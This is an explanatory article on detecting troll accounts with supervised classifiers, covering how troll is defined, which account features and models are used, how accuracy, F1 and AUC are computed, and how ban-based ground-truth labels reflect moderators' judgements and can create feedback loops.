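# Detecting troll accounts on social networks with supervised learning, and the problem of ground truth

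## How a classifier learns to recognise troll accounts

Troll detection means finding the accounts on a social network, forum or comment section whose owners harass, provoke or deceive other users. *A Survey on Troll Detection* (Tomaiuolo, Lombardo and colleagues, 2020) applies the word "troll" to people who offend others to make them angry, people who want to dominate every discussion, and people who try to manipulate opinion. The last group includes the operators of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation accused of interfering in the 2016 US presidential election. Moderators cannot read every account on a large platform, so researchers have tried to automate the search, mostly with supervised learning. They gather accounts that somebody has already labelled "troll" or "normal", and a program called a classifier works out a rule that reproduces those labels and can also label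 other accounts. The set of labels that a study treats as correct is its ground truth.

Research on troll detection is fairly new. In February 2020, Tomaiuolo and colleagues counted 51 papers on the subject in the Scopus database, with a clear rise after 2015. They sorted the methods by the information used: single posts, whole discussion threads, a user's behaviour over time, or the relations between users. More recent surveys cover related problems. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Graph-based Fake Account Detection*, cover fake accounts of every kind, and *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) covers automated ones. These problems only partly overlap with troll detection, because a troll may be a real person posting by hand under a real name, but they share much of the same methods.

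### Why judge accounts and not messages

A single message often contains too little information to show whether it is abusive. *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues, 2018) describes a tweet which announced that time was up and that something "should have happened long ago". The tweet contained no slur or hate-related word, but it was a reply to a tweet that mentioned the Holocaust, and its author's profile displayed white-supremacist imagery that would make the threat clear to anyone who opened it. Bullying is also hard to recognise from one message because it usually consists of repetition. *Mean Birds* (Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2017) points out that a tweet can seem normal on its own but turn out to be part of a bullying campaign when read alongside the same user's other tweets.

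Account-level classification, which judges a whole account from its profile and history, fits only part of what moderators do. Patreon's *Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists 66,434 enforcement actions against individual items during 2025, compared with 1,989 account suspensions and 3,165 account removals. Discord's *Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes penalties ranging from warnings and limits on features to the removal of accounts and entire servers. Moderators on such platforms can often use judgements about single messages, and the account matters most when they are considering a heavy penalty.

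Judging whole accounts also has drawbacks. *Like Sheep Among Wolves* (2018) suggests that this may make people who only occasionally post hate speech harder to find. Ribeiro and colleagues worry that a platform could suspend someone for "contextual" reasons without being able to point to anything that person wrote, and suggest using the classifier only as a first step before human review. Researchers can also combine information about users and messages. *Will I Get Hate Speech* (2025) cites work by Mosca, Wich and Groh in which information about the user improved a classifier of messages.

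### From accounts to a table

Fornacciari, Mordonini and colleagues (2018) followed the usual steps to build TrollPacifier, a system for Twitter described in *A Holistic System for Troll Detection on Twitter*. They searched for tweets in which people complained to Twitter's official support accounts about another user, with words such as "troll" or "stalk", and collected 3,000 of the users named. As a control group of normal users, they took 3,000 people who had written tweets containing common words like "the". Human judges then read through timelines and discussions until they had identified 500 trolls and 500 normal accounts. For each account, the researchers computed 224 features, which are measured properties such as posts per day.

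The data form a table with one row per account, one column per feature and a final column for the label. The researchers train the classifier on some of the rows and test it on rows they held back. Whoever deploys it sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags an account.

Features fall into four groups. Profile features come from the account's page and include its age in days, whether it still has the default picture, and whether the platform has verified it. Ribeiro and colleagues found that hateful accounts were newer than normal ones, possibly because Twitter bans them early.

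Activity and timing features describe what an account does and when, such as the share of its posts that are replies, the largest number of posts it makes in any one thread, and the gap between one post and the next. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared 99 Reddit accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency with ordinary users. The trolls followed one action with another within a minute 25.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% for the ordinary users.

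Text features include readability scores, the proportion of swear words, and the similarity between a post and the posts just before it in the thread. *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2015) found that commenters whom moderators later banned wrote posts that were harder to read and less similar to others in the thread, though the differences were small. Vocabulary can mislead, as the hateful users in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues swore more than normal users but used fewer words related to hate, anger and terrorism.

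Many text features are measured on single posts, and the researcher has to combine those measurements into one value per account. Ribeiro and colleagues represented each word as a list of 300 numbers that reflects how people use it, averaged those lists over each tweet, and averaged again over up to 200 tweets. One vicious tweet among 200 mild ones barely changes such an average, so an account that offends only occasionally can go undetected.

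Network features describe an account's connections: how many followers it has for each account it follows, how many different users it mentions, and how central it is in the retweet network. Chatzakou and colleagues found this family the most effective for spotting aggressive users. But the families overlap a good deal. When Fornacciari and colleagues removed any one of their six groups of features, their best classifier was still at least 89.5% accurate, compared with 95.5% when it used all six.

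### What the classifier does with the table

A random forest consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns, such as whether an account posts more than 40 times a day and, if so, whether it is less than a month old. The answers lead to a classification as troll or normal. To build a tree, the algorithm picks the question that best separates trolls from normal accounts, then repeats the process within each resulting group. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of the accounts it trained on. To reduce this problem, the forest grows hundreds of trees, each from a random sample of the accounts and with a random choice of columns at every question. The share of trees that vote "troll" is the account's score. Gradient boosting also combines decision trees, but builds them one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

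A support vector machine represents each account as a point in space, with one dimension for every feature. With just two features, such as posts per day and number of followers, the accounts are dots on a sheet of paper, and the algorithm finds the line that leaves the widest empty strip between trolls and normal accounts. If the two groups overlap, it allows some dots on the wrong side but adds a penalty for each. With 224 features, the line becomes a flat surface in 224 dimensions, but the method is the same. An account's score is its distance from the surface, positive on the troll side and negative on the other.

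In the TrollPacifier experiments, the random forest did best on each of the six feature groups taken alone, but the support vector machine did best on all 224 features together, with 95.5% accuracy compared to the random forest's 88.3%.

Both methods classify each account from its own features alone. A graph-based classifier also uses the links between accounts. GraphSAGE, a common design, samples the accounts connected to a given account, summarises their features, and joins the summary to the account's own features. A second round brings in the neighbours' neighbours. Training adjusts how the algorithm combines these features so that its outputs for trolls and normal accounts differ as much as possible. The neighbours don't need labels, which is an advantage when a study has labels for only 5,000 out of 100,000 accounts.

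On such a dataset, Ribeiro and colleagues reached an AUC (a ranking measure explained below) of 95% with GraphSAGE, compared with 88% for gradient boosting on the same features. GraphSAGE probably did better because hateful users were often linked to each other, with about 41% of their retweets being of other hateful users. Where trolls connect mainly to ordinary people, the same averaging can make the two groups harder to tell apart because it mixes their features, as Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan explain. Several newer designs therefore try to learn which links connect accounts of the same kind. Current systems also often combine families. *ALETHEIA* (2025) feeds network features and numerical representations of text into a GraphSAGE model, and reports an F1 score 3.7% better than earlier methods on a Reddit influence campaign.

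### Testing on unseen accounts

A classifier could score perfectly on its training accounts by memorising them, so it has to be tested on other accounts. Because labelled accounts are scarce, the standard method is cross-validation, which uses every account for both training and testing. In the five-fold version that Ribeiro and colleagues used, the researcher divides the labelled accounts into five parts, trains the classifier on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been tested once. The researcher then reports the average of the five results. Fornacciari and colleagues used ten parts and repeated the whole procedure ten times with different divisions. When trolls are rare, like the 99 among 12,064 accounts in *Beyond Content*, a random division could leave one part with hardly any. Schneider and colleagues therefore used a stratified version, which keeps the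 proportion of trolls the same in every part.

The procedure works only if the test accounts stay out of every earlier step, which is easy to get wrong. One TrollPacifier feature is a score for abusive wording. To produce it, Fornacciari and colleagues trained a separate text classifier on the posts and troll or non-troll labels of all 6,000 accounts in their first collection. The final 1,000 accounts came from that same collection, so the score already reflected their labels, a problem known as leakage. It probably did little damage here, since the system still reached about 94% accuracy without its sentiment features, which include the abuse score.

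### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier has judged 100 accounts, 20 of which carry the label "troll". The numbers are invented.

| | Labelled troll | Labelled normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all accounts on which classifier and label agree, here 15 plus 70 out of 100, or 85%. That is only slightly better than the 80% a classifier would get by never flagging anybody. In the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, about 11% of the annotated users were hateful, so flagging nobody would have given 89% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for gradient boosting and 90.9% for GraphSAGE. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting Deceptive Activities* (2024), which assessed 36 studies of fake news, spam and fake accounts, lists poor handling of such unequal classes among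 the main sources of bias in those studies.

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are labelled as trolls: 15 out of 25, or 60%. It depends partly on how rare trolls are, and would be lower on a platform where they make up less than a fifth of accounts. Recall is the share of labelled trolls that the classifier flags: 15 out of 20, or 75%. Lowering the threshold would raise recall by catching some of the five missed trolls, but would usually reduce precision by also flagging some of the 70 unflagged normal accounts.

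F1 puts the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. Flagging all 100 accounts would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%, but an F1 of only 0.33. Some studies report macro-F1, which treats each class in turn as the one to find and averages the resulting F1 scores. For the normal accounts in the table, precision is 70 out of 75 and recall is 70 out of 80, which gives an F1 of 0.90. The macro-F1 is therefore 0.78, which is higher than the F1 for trolls alone because normal accounts are easier to classify.

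AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen troll a higher score than a randomly chosen normal account, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Twenty trolls and 80 normal accounts make 1,600 pairs. The order of 1,100 of these is known from the table. Each of the 15 flagged trolls scores higher than each of the 70 unflagged normal accounts, which gives 1,050 pairs in the right order. Each of the five missed trolls scores lower than each of the ten wrongly flagged accounts, which gives 50 pairs in the wrong order. The other 500 pairs depend on the exact scores. If 390 of them are in the right order, the AUC is 1,440 / 1,600, or 0.90. The same classifier can therefore have an AUC of 0.90 and a precision of 60%, and a reader who sees only the AUC will probably overestimate how good it is.

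### Agreement with the labeller

All of these measures are calculated as if the labels were correct. The ten flagged accounts in the "Labelled normal" column count as errors, but a few of them may be trolls the labeller overlooked, and the table would look the same either way. Cheng and colleagues used moderators' bans as their ground truth, so the moderators decided who was disruptive. They also saw signs that many users who deserved a ban never received one, and flagging such a user would count as an error by the classifier.

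Labels can also mark ordinary users as trolls. When Fornacciari and colleagues looked through about a hundred accounts from their first collection, they estimated that more than a quarter of the accused users had not behaved antisocially. A classifier with a perfect score on that raw list would have learned to predict whom people on Twitter complain about. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the most informative group of features concerned deleted posts. The moderators who deleted the posts also issued the bans, so part of that classifier's success reflects how consistent the moderators' decisions are.

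The 85% in the invented table is the rate at which a classifier agreed with a labeller. The value of that agreement depends on whether the labeller was a moderator, an annoyed user, a paid annotator, a platform investigator, or a researcher who already knew who had written the posts.

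## What counts as a troll, and why intent is hard to observe

Published definitions of a troll differ on which accounts qualify. Most depend on the intent of the person behind the account, which labellers cannot see.

### Deceivers, provokers and paid manipulators

In *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, Donath describes a troll as above all an impostor. She studied Usenet, a network of text discussion groups that predates the web, and calls trolling "a game about identity deception" that most of the players never agreed to play. In spring 1995, for example, a user who signed as Cheryl joined the wedding groups and posed as an authority on etiquette. She called balloons vulgar and told couples who could not afford a full formal wedding to go to city hall instead. She kept lapsing from her proper manner into name-calling, and readers concluded that she was a troll. Donath's definition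 depends on the false persona, so a troll need not insult anybody.

The linguist Claire Hardaker based her definition on how ordinary users talk about trolls. For *Trolling in asynchronous computer-mediated communication* (2010), she searched nine years of posts in a horse-riding newsgroup and found over 2,000 uses of "troll" and related words. She concluded that a troll pretends to want to belong to the group but intends to cause disruption or conflict for their own amusement. This definition keeps Donath's element of deception and adds a motive. In Hardaker's looser 2013 version, quoted in CASS's *Trolling* (2014), deception is only one option alongside aggression and manipulation, amusement is only the typical motive, and "(perceived)" follows "deliberate".

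Psychologists have concentrated on trolling for amusement. Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus (2014), in *Trolls just want to have fun*, define trolling as deceptive, destructive or disruptive behaviour online "with no apparent instrumental purpose". They gave people personality questionnaires and asked about their online habits. In the larger of their two studies, sadism had a correlation of 0.68 with a four-question trolling scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is very high for personality research, but the two questionnaires have similar items. One trolling item is about enjoying spoiling games for other players, and one sadism item is about enjoying jokes at other people's expense. Buckels, Trapnell and colleagues (2018), in *Internet Trolling and Everyday Sadism*, again found a strong association among 1,715 respondents, who also reported on their own trolling.

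None of this describes someone who is paid to troll. *A Survey on Troll Detection* includes people whom companies and political parties pay to sway opinion, and mentions a US Congress list of 2,752 Twitter accounts allegedly tied to the Internet Research Agency. Definitions based on amusement exclude that agency's employees, who have an obvious instrumental purpose and may find the work dull. Donath's definition includes them if they pose as someone else, such as a housewife from Ohio. Two studies can therefore both report success at detecting "trolls" while detecting entirely different kinds of account.

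### Why intent stays hidden

Trolls have good reason not to admit what they are doing. Hardaker found one open declaration of an intent to troll in the more than 2,000 mentions of trolling she studied, and she warns that even this person may have been trying to save face after criticism. CASS gives a similar rate of about one confession per 1,000 mentions. Denials are no more useful, since an innocent person and a troll would both deny the charge. Hardaker also points out that a sophisticated troll may never arouse suspicion, so any list of accused trolls will tend to miss the most sophisticated ones.

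Donath describes a self-described college student who asked a motorcycle newsgroup whether one of the most powerful bikes on sale would suit a beginner, adding that his father would buy him anything. Some readers answered angrily and some gave advice, but most suspected a hoax. Several noticed that he was not writing from a university address, which is weak evidence because students can have private accounts too. The readers never settled whether he was sincere. In another case, a user called keffo, who claimed to be a girl in eighth grade, told a cat newsgroup to spray hydrogen peroxide to stop cats clawing the furniture, which could have injured the cats' eyes. Readers had only the text to judge by until the administrator of keffo's network, who had access to the account records, disclosed that the account belonged to a male university student.

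A definition of trolling can avoid this problem by leaving intent out. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) defines trolling as any behaviour outside the bounds that a community accepts, including swearing, personal attacks and off-topic posts, whether or not the user meant to cause trouble. People can apply this definition by reading posts, which makes it practical for large studies. But it also covers people whom hardly anybody would call trolls.

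### Harassers, spammers, bots and sockpuppets

"Troll" is easy to confuse with several related terms because they describe different aspects of an account, and one account can fit several of them at once. "Harasser" and "hateful user" describe what an account posts, "bot" and "sockpuppet" describe who or what runs it, and "spammer", like most senses of "troll", describes what the account is for.

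A harasser attacks or insults people, whatever the motive. Many trolls do this, but keffo's advice about cats insulted nobody. And a man who sends threats to a former partner under his own name is harassing her without deceiving anyone or playing a game. Cyberbullying is narrower than harassment. Cheng and colleagues use the term for repeated behavior that is meant to harm and aimed at particular people, while their definition of trolling can include a single careless remark addressed to no one.

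*Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) separates "uncivil" comments, which contain profanity or personal attacks, from "hateful" ones, which demean people for their gender, religion, region or similar traits. A troll may post a hateful comment to watch people react, and another user may post the same words because they sincerely believe them. No classifier could tell the two users apart from that text alone.

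Spammers usually want to sell something and gain nothing from annoying people. Hardaker uses "spam trolling" for senseless or repetitive posts that are meant to annoy. Spammers are easier to tell from trolls by their whole accounts than by single posts. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) contrasts automated accounts that post only spam with abusive accounts, which also join many ordinary conversations.

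A bot is an account run by software. Some bots troll, but others do harmless things such as posting the weather forecast. Trolling accounts can also be run by people, and the Internet Research Agency allegedly used human operators as well as bots. A sockpuppet is an extra account that someone uses to pose as a different person. Trolls can use one to return after a ban, and one member of the newsgroup Hardaker studied predicted that a troll would soon return with a new name and perhaps a new gender. But people also open second accounts for harmless reasons, such as asking about an illness without colleagues finding out.

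### Five hard cases

The definitions come apart most clearly on accounts near the boundary.

| Account | Deceiver | Provoker for amusement | Paid manipulator | Breaker of community norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere newcomer with naive questions | No | No | No | Only if off-topic |
| Sarcastic regular | No | Sometimes | No | Often |
| Partisan in a heated week | No | No | No | If abusive |
| Victim who hits back | No | No | No | If abusive |
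| Polite paid propagandist | If the persona is false | No | Yes | Usually not |

The best evidence of a newcomer's intent is their later behaviour. Hardaker suggests that someone who continues troll-like behaviour after a warning is probably a troll, while a sincere beginner would presumably take some of the advice or ask a sensible follow-up question. But an accusation can prevent this evidence from appearing. One user in her data responded to suspicion by announcing that they would stop posting, which either a hurt beginner or an exposed troll might do. Donath adds that groups with long experience of trolls become quick to reject honest questions.

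Whether sarcasm is trolling depends on the audience. The coders in the 2017 study counted it as trolling, for example when a participant told another commenter that they sounded "very white, and very male". Among people who know each other, the same tone can be friendly. Hardaker describes "mock trolling", in which regulars parody trolls to amuse the group. Her example is a fake plea for help with a dying horse, signed "trollerita". The replies are the best guide, especially whether the target jokes back or complains. A feature that counts negative words would help little because sarcasm often contains none.

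A researcher needs a longer posting history to recognise the partisan. Kumar and colleagues mention that events such as the murder of George Floyd set off waves of toxic comments across all of Reddit. Researchers who collect troll accounts during such a wave will pick up people who are civil for the rest of the year, and can only discover this by comparing the same accounts' posts from other months.

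Hardaker reserves "trolling" for aggression as an end in itself and calls aggression in response to a perceived threat "flaming", so on her terms a victim who hits back is not a troll. Telling the two apart is hard because attackers and victims are often the same people. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025), a study of comments on proposed code changes on the software site GitHub, found that developers who had often written toxic comments were more likely to become targets themselves and to offend again. The order of the replies may also not show who started a quarrel, because the first insult may have come in a private message or on another site, outside the classifier's data.

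A polite propagandist's posts can each look ordinary. The propagandist's employer or the platform holds most of the evidence that would establish whether the account is a troll, such as payments, instructions from the employer, or many accounts logging in from one internet address.

### Trait or situation

Account-level classification depends on three assumptions. People must differ in a fairly stable way in how much they troll, or last year's posts would be little help in predicting next year's. The difference has to show up in something a classifier can measure. And trolls have to behave differently from people who honestly disagree, or the system will flag dissenters.

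The 2017 study is the best-known challenge to the first premise. Cheng and colleagues recruited 667 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them five minutes to answer 15 quiz questions. Some participants got easy questions, such as unscrambling "PAPHY", and others got hard ones, such as "DEANYON". Both groups learned how their scores compared with a supposed average of eight correct answers. The hard-quiz group averaged 1.9, compared with 11.2 for the easy-quiz group, and reported a worse mood on a questionnaire.

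Everyone then had to comment on an article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton in the 2016 Democratic primaries. The first three comments below it were either civil or troll-like, depending on the condition. Two experts judged whether each post was trolling, without knowing which condition it came from. The table gives the share they judged to be trolling.

| | Civil first comments | Troll-like first comments |
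|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

The hard quiz raised the odds of a troll post by 89%, and the troll-like comments raised them by 68%. Because the researchers assigned people to the conditions, this is good evidence that mood and surroundings cause some trolling. It is weaker evidence about serious abuse. Over a third of posts counted as trolling even in the mildest condition, partly because the definition was so broad. One post that counted as off-topic trolling said only that Ted Cruz had a very good chance of becoming president. Participants also had to write something to complete the task, whereas most people annoyed by an article can close the page.

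The researchers then analyzed 16.5 million comments on CNN.com, using flags from other users as a sign of trolling. About 26% of flagged posts came from people with no flags in earlier discussions. This share doesn't show how many were ordinary users having a bad day, because the data covered only nine months and a habitual troll's first flagged post in that period would also be counted.

To compare situation with personal history, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, to predict whether a post would be flagged. Features of the preceding posts in the discussion, chiefly whether any of the last five had been flagged, gave an AUC of 0.74. The user's overall record of flags gave 0.66, as did a model that learned a separate rate for each user. The article's topic gave 0.58, the user's most recent activity 0.60, and the time of day and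 day of the week 0.53. Combining preceding posts with recent activity gave 0.77, and adding everything else raised this only to 0.78. The researchers concluded that the situation explains trolling better than an inherent trait does.

That comparison is somewhat biased against personal history. Before the analysis, the researchers removed everyone whom moderators had banned and users whose posts had all been deleted, so the most persistent trolls were missing. The features describing the preceding posts, which counted as context, also recorded whether the same user had written them, so they included some personal history. The researchers treated a flag on the user's last post elsewhere as a sign of bad mood, though it could just as well indicate bad character. The chance of a second flag did fall as more time passed between the two posts, which fits a passing mood, but they concede that people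 with better self-control may wait longer before posting again.

A more basic problem with using these results as evidence against account-level detection is that the model predicts single posts. A person's tendencies can hardly affect the next post yet matter a great deal over many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user offends in 10% of posts and another in 2%. The next post from either will probably be civil, but after 200 posts the first user will have offended about 20 times and the second about four, making them fairly easy to tell apart.

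### How concentrated is abuse?

Defenders of the trait view often reply that a few accounts produce most of the abuse. Kim and Noh studied 260 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform. They found that the most active 10% of commenters wrote about half of the comments, and that frequent commenters were significantly more likely to post uncivil and hateful ones. Kumar and colleagues counted Reddit accounts with at least one comment that scored above 0.9 for "severe toxicity" on Perspective, a Google tool that rates comments from 0 to 1. Over 18 months, there were 929,000 such accounts, or 3.1% of those that posted.

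Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked Americans to guess what share of Reddit accounts post such content, and the average guess was about 41%. When they recounted the accounts with looser thresholds, the share rose to 13.9% at a threshold of 0.8 and 33.1% at 0.5, so whether abusers are a tiny minority depends a good deal on the threshold. The looser counts are probably too high, however, because when Kumar and colleagues read comments scoring above 0.5 from accounts outside their abusive group, they judged only 19% to be toxic.

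The Reddit figures are also weaker evidence that toxicity is concentrated in a few accounts than they first appear. Kumar and colleagues counted toxic comments only from the abusive 3.1% of accounts, so all 14 million toxic comments in the dataset came from those accounts. An account that posts constantly also has many more chances to post a single toxic comment. The abusive accounts wrote a third of all comments on Reddit, and only about one in 40 of their comments was toxic.

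Kumar and colleagues classed 71% of abusive accounts as occasional abusers, 24% as moderate and 4.3% as serial. They also attribute 71% of toxic comments to the occasional abusers, which is hard to reconcile with the category names because it would mean that these accounts wrote as many toxic comments on average as the rest. If the figure is right, removing every serial abuser would leave most of the toxic comments. The figure also fits their finding that 92.8% of the people who received toxic replies experienced only isolated incidents.

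Kumar and colleagues provide better evidence for a stable tendency, from a check they ran for another purpose. They read samples of comments that scored above 0.8 and found that 72% of those from accounts with at least one extremely toxic comment really were toxic, compared with 29% of those from other accounts. The repeat offenders in the GitHub study also suggest a stable tendency, but the characteristics of the participants in that study explained little of the toxicity overall.

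People probably differ in how readily they troll, and when they do it depends a lot on circumstances. The sadism researchers broadly agree, and wrote in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that "context and character" combine to produce hurtful behaviour. An account's long-run rate of abuse is therefore a more defensible target for a classifier than a permanent label based on a single episode.

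### From character to behaviour

The second premise is weaker if "troll" means a type of personality. In *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to 114 Reddit users who had agreed to share their comments, nearly 57,000 in total. Users who scored higher for traits such as sadistic cruelty reported being uncivil more often, but none of the traits significantly predicted how toxic their comments were. With 114 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and committed trolls may be reluctant to share their accounts. Still, the result casts doubt on detectors that claim to find sadists. The comments did reflect users' own reports of being uncivil and of being targeted. Cerulli and colleagues could therefore detect involvement in hostile exchanges, but this is common to attackers and victims.

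Honest disagreement can be mistaken for trolling, and Hardaker remarks that one person may see a troll where another sees active debate. Buckels and colleagues did find a difference in motive. In their 2014 survey, sadism was associated with enjoying trolling but had no significant overall link with enjoying debate. Differences in the text can be much smaller. On CNN.com, negative words made up 3.7% of flagged posts and 3.4% of the others. Other users' reactions distinguished the posts far better, with downvotes making up 58% of the votes on flagged posts and 30% on the rest. But people also downvote opinions they dislike, so a classifier that relies on such reactions may learn to flag unpopular users.

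## Accounts that their own community bans or accuses

Communities produce labels for trolls when moderators ban people and when users block each other, mark each other as foes or call each other trolls. A researcher who uses one of these judgements as ground truth does not have to guess at anyone's intent, because a troll is defined as whoever the community rejects. However, the labels then also reflect the community's mistakes and grudges.

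### Predicting bans on three news sites

In 2015, Cheng and colleagues published the best-known study of bans. Disqus, a company that runs comment sections, gave them the complete record of CNN.com (general news), Breitbart.com (politics) and IGN.com (gaming) from March 2012 to August 2013. The data covered 1.7 million users and nearly 40 million posts. Disqus also supplied a list of about 48,700 banned users, who made up between 1.7% and 3.3% of the users on each site.

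The researchers kept only about a quarter of these banned users. They dropped users who had written fewer than five posts or had joined before the records began. They also dropped anyone whose posts contained links, to get rid of spammers, and anyone with more than one ban, because a temporary ban might change how a person behaves. That last filter may have removed some of the most persistent trolls. Of the 11,872 users who remained, 88% came from CNN.

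A typical banned user on CNN had written 264 posts before the ban, while the average user wrote 22, so a classifier could have scored well just by picking out people who post a lot. To prevent this, the researchers paired each banned user with a never-banned one who had posted about as much, both in total and per day. This matching makes the task somewhat harder than telling banned users from everybody else.

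The classifier, a random forest, used a user's first ten posts to predict whether moderators would ever ban that user. Half of the users in the data had been banned. The 35 features came in four sets. Two were of kinds already described: post features, such as readability, and activity features, such as posts per day. Community features recorded other users' votes, replies and reports. Moderator features recorded deletions, including the share of the ten posts that moderators deleted and whether that share was rising.

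The table gives the AUC as the researchers added each set.

| Information available | CNN | IGN | Breitbart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post features | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Post and activity features | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Post, activity and community features | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| All four sets | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Share of posts deleted, alone | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Averaged over the sites, the full classifier had an AUC of 0.82. The AUC was 0.79 without the moderator features and 0.73 using only the share of deleted posts. With five posts instead of ten, the AUC was nearly as high, at 0.80.

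Although the average drops only from 0.82 to 0.79, the classifier still depends on earlier judgements of the user, because votes and reports are judgements too. With only the post and activity features, which describe what users themselves write and do, the average falls to about 0.71. Much of the classifier's success therefore comes from other people's early reactions, and it is partly predicting that the community will continue to dislike a user it already dislikes.

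The classifier's precision was 0.80 on data in which half the users were banned, but it would be much lower on the real sites, where 2% or 3% of users were banned.

### Banned users who look normal at first

About half of the banned users had more than 50% of their posts deleted. The classifier caught 99% of these users but only 41% of the rest.

The reason is mainly timing. Moderators deleted many of the heavily deleted users' posts from the start, so the first ten posts already set these users apart. The lightly deleted users had about the same deletion rate as never-banned users until the second half of their time on the site. Then they began to post more often, in fewer threads and less on topic, and deletions rose, all too late to appear in the first ten posts. The lightly deleted users also wrote about twice as many posts before the ban, so ten posts covered a smaller part of their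 history.

Cheng and colleagues partly corrected for this by giving the lightly deleted users more weight in training, which raised recall for those users to 0.57 but lowered it to 0.97 for the others. They also trained a separate classifier only to tell lightly deleted users from never-banned ones, and it reached a recall of 0.83 and an AUC of 0.79.

The recall of 0.99 is less useful than it sounds. A moderator who has just deleted six of a user's first ten posts hardly needs a program to identify that user, although it could speed up the decision, since the average banned user on CNN lasted 42 days and had 124 posts deleted before the ban. An early warning would be more useful for users whose posts were deleted less often, but many of them had not done much wrong after ten posts, and banning them then would punish them for what they were expected to do later.

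### What a ban measures

Outside raters also saw a difference between banned and never-banned users. The researchers sampled 200 of each from every site and took one post from either the first or the last tenth of each user's history. Paid raters scored how appropriate each post was from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written it. On CNN, early posts averaged 3.0 for banned users and 3.5 for never-banned users, while late posts averaged 2.3 and 3.2. The banned users started out worse and deteriorated more, although the raters often disagreed (their agreement was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

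The moderators changed as well. To compare posts of equal quality, the researchers trained a text classifier on 6,000 rated posts and used it to estimate the quality of others. They then paired posts from the first tenth of users' histories with posts of similar estimated quality from the last tenth. The later post was more likely to be deleted if the user was eventually banned, but timing made no difference for users who were never banned.

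Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a bias against users the community recognises. The evidence is suggestive, but the quality estimates were crude. The text classifier had an AUC of only 0.70 and used only the words of a post, so it could not detect that a post was off topic or was a repeated attempt to bait the same person. Moderators may also have good reason to be stricter with someone who has broken the rules before. Under either interpretation, a ban partly reflects a user's reputation, and two users who write equally bad posts can get different labels.

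The researchers compared users who had at least four of their first five posts deleted with users who had at most one deleted, matching them so that their first five posts were of similar estimated quality. The users with more deletions wrote worse posts in their next five. If the deletions caused this, moderators had helped to create some of the trolls they later banned. But the researchers did not assign deletions at random, and the moderators may have spotted real offences that the text classifier missed. Users who commit such offences would probably have written worse posts later anyway.

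The timing of bans also causes problems. Many banned users had started with high deletion rates that then fell, so they were banned while they were, in a sense, improving. Moderators also reverse some bans. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) collected public moderation logs that contain 902 bans and 141 unbans, but these numbers do not give a reversal rate because some of the unbans may have ended bans from before the logs began. Bluesky restores an account's standing after a successful appeal, according to its *Updates to Our Moderation Process* from November 2025. A list of bans compiled before the appeals are over will label some people as trolls whom the platform later clears.

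The absence of a sanction is even weaker evidence. Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, and in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked the labels that its official service attaches to harmful posts. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample. But in 1,000 random posts, they judged 4.5 times as many to be harmful as the service had labelled, so its recall was 0.222. These figures rest on the researchers' own judgements of posts, not accounts. Even so, if a moderation service misses most harmful posts, some of the people who write them will end up among a study's "normal" users.

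### When predictions guide the next bans

Training a classifier on bans becomes a bigger problem once the site uses the classifier to decide whom to ban. For example, two groups of 100 users might break the rules equally often, but the classifier gives group A higher scores because moderators banned similar people in the past. Moderators therefore watch group A closely and ban 60 of its members, but they ban only 20 from group B, whose posts they rarely check. When the site retrains the classifier on these bans, group A appears to contain three times as many trolls, so the new classifier ranks its members even higher. The new classifier may also predict the latest bans more accurately without getting better at finding people who break the rules.

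The findings from 2015 suggest two ways such a loop could reinforce itself. Moderators delete more posts from users they have learned to recognise, even for the same behaviour, and each deletion raises those users' scores. And if unfair deletions make people write worse, some users whom the classifier wrongly flags will eventually write posts that justify the flag. Cheng and colleagues tested their classifier only on past bans, so they could not observe whether this happens.

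*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) provides more direct evidence that classifiers learn moderators' sensitivities. It trained classifiers on the moderation decisions of Reddit communities, which often remove criticism of their moderators. The researchers then used chatbots to write 50 comments that contained the word "mod" but criticised nobody. Of 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50. These classifiers judge single comments, but an account-level system trained on the same decisions could learn to treat people who discuss the moderators as trolls.

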